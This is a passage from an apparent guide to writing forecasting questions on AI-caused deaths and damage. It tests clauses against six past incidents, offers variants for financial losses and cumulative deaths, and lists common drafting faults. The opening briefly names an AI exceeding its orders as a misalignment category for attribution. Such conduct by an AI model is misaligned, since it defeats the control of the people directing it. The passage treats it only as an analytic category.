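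Allowing only one answer per case hides some overlap. If a terrorist intended the deaths and the AI also exceeded his orders, the case counts only as "intended by a person". A writer interested mainly in misalignment should instead give priority to the answer that covers an AI exceeding its orders.

### Six past cases

The table applies the draft to six cases, ignoring the dates and the number of deaths. It includes the remaining clauses even after a No, because a case that fails one clause can still reveal a fault in another. The last column shows which child question would apply if the parent question resolved Yes.

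| Case | Is it AI? | Did it contribute? | Does it pass the human-review clause? | Is there enough public evidence? | Child answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Air France 447 | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Neither |
| Uber crash in Tempe | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Neither |
| Tesla crash in Key Largo | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Neither |
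| School in Minab | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No | Neither, if planners mistook the school for a military building |
| Adam Raine | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No | Neither, on the public evidence |

The human-review clause causes five of the six disputes, mainly because the phrase "had the information" is ambiguous. Both the Uber operator and the Tesla driver could have seen the danger, but neither was looking at the road. One panellist might decide that they had the information because it was in front of them, and another that they lacked it because they hadn't seen it. The Air France crew had working instruments for most of the descent, but also a misleading stall warning. In the Minab case, nobody outside the Pentagon knows what the reviewers saw. In Adam Raine's case, the clause doesn't make clear whether OpenAI was "supervising" the chatbot when its systems allegedly tracked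 his messages.

The clause also covers cases that the causal test can already decide. If an officer would have attacked a target whatever the software recommended, the event fails the third clause. If the officer relied on the recommendation, the software contributed, even if the officer was careless.

| | Clause 4 |
|---|---|
| Before | An event does not count if a person who approved the AI's output, or was responsible for supervising the system, had the information, authority and time to prevent the deaths. |
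| After | Human approval, negligence, failure to intervene, crime or suicide does not exclude an event. The panel considers such acts only when it applies clauses 3 and 5. |

The new wording removes all five disputes about human review, but it settles the final answer in only one case, the Tempe crash, which changes from disputed to Yes. Both air crashes were already No because their software followed fixed rules. The other three cases still depend on whether the AI contributed, and those disputes are mostly about facts. If a strike like the one in Minab were the only candidate and its records stayed secret, the platform would annul the question.

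A drawback of the revision is that a bridge collapse now counts even if an engineer carefully reviewed the AI's design and missed an error, though Carlini would blame the engineer. The new clause was written to fit these six cases, so a writer should also test it on others.

### A variant for financial damage

The title changes to "at least $1 billion in damage", and these clauses replace the originals:

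- *Event.* One action, failure or coordinated attack must cause at least $1 billion in damage, in 2026 dollars, within 90 days. The damage must begin within the dates in the title. It includes repairs, medical costs, stolen money that nobody recovers, and output lost while a service is down. It excludes falls in market value, fines, punitive damages, wages lost to competition from AI, any price put on a death, and damage to military targets that an armed force meant to hit.
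- *Contribution.* The comparison is the same, but the damage must have been at least $1 billion lower without the AI's error or help.
- *Intention.* The answers refer to damage instead of deaths.

The question needs to say explicitly that losses in market value don't count as damage. A commenter on *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* asked whether it would count that technology companies lost roughly $1 trillion in market value when the Chinese model DeepSeek became popular. Investors were reacting to a new competitor, which is not what most people mean by an AI disaster.

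Counting lost wages as damage could also make the question's threshold too easy to reach. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes an expert who objected to a survey's $1 million threshold. If 200 graphic designers who each earned $50,000 a year lost a year's work to AI, the loss would be $10 million. At the same wage, 20,000 people out of work for a year would lose $1 billion.

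Metaculus generally prefers to adjust for inflation when a question resolves ten or more years away. This question resolves sooner, but the adjustment takes little work. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in 2026 dollars would be about $1.16 billion in 2031.

### A variant for cumulative deaths

The title changes to "at least 1,000 deaths in one calendar year from 2027 to 2031". Three clauses change:

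- *Deaths.* The panel adds up deaths from separate events in the same calendar year, leaving out combatants whom an armed force meant to kill.
- *Contribution.* A death counts if, more likely than not, the person would have survived under the comparison in the original clause. If the panel can't judge a group of deaths individually, it uses the best published estimate of how many fewer people would have died. It counts no death twice.
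- *Intention.* The answer that fits the most deaths in the first qualifying year applies. A tie is undetermined.

The threshold is higher because small numbers of deaths add up quickly. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* had linked automotive AI in the United States to at least 25 confirmed deaths by 2023. Being linked to a death is a much looser standard than the test used here, but a threshold of 50 deaths a year across all uses of AI would still probably be too low to be informative.

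This variant counts deaths from errors by driverless cars even if the cars save more lives than they take.

### A checklist of faults

Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* warns about ambiguous terms, trivial pathways and badly chosen parameters, which are among the faults described below. Even ordinary words can need defining. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about cultured meat that needed an arbiter, partly because nobody had defined "restaurant" or "regularly sell".

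A precise detail can also exclude an event that readers expected to count. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a major government would restrict an AI model's initial release on safety grounds. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models had already been released.

| Fault | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous term | Two careful readers give different answers for the same past case |
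| Missing baseline | People agree on what happened but disagree about whether AI caused it |
| Misleading title | Commenters argue from the title, and the criteria contradict them |
| Trivial pathway | The question can resolve Yes because of something nobody was worried about |
| Badly chosen threshold | Forecasts start close to 0% or 100% and stay there |
| Overlapping answers | The children add up to more than the parent |
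| Missing decider | The text leaves the method "to be determined", as Manifold's *100 attributable agentic human deaths from AI before a human gigadeath event* does |
| Deadline too early | An event in the last month could not count, because no evidence would be ready |
| No route to No | The only realistic outcomes are Yes and annulment |
| Overly narrow detail | An event that seems to be what the question was about fails on a technicality |
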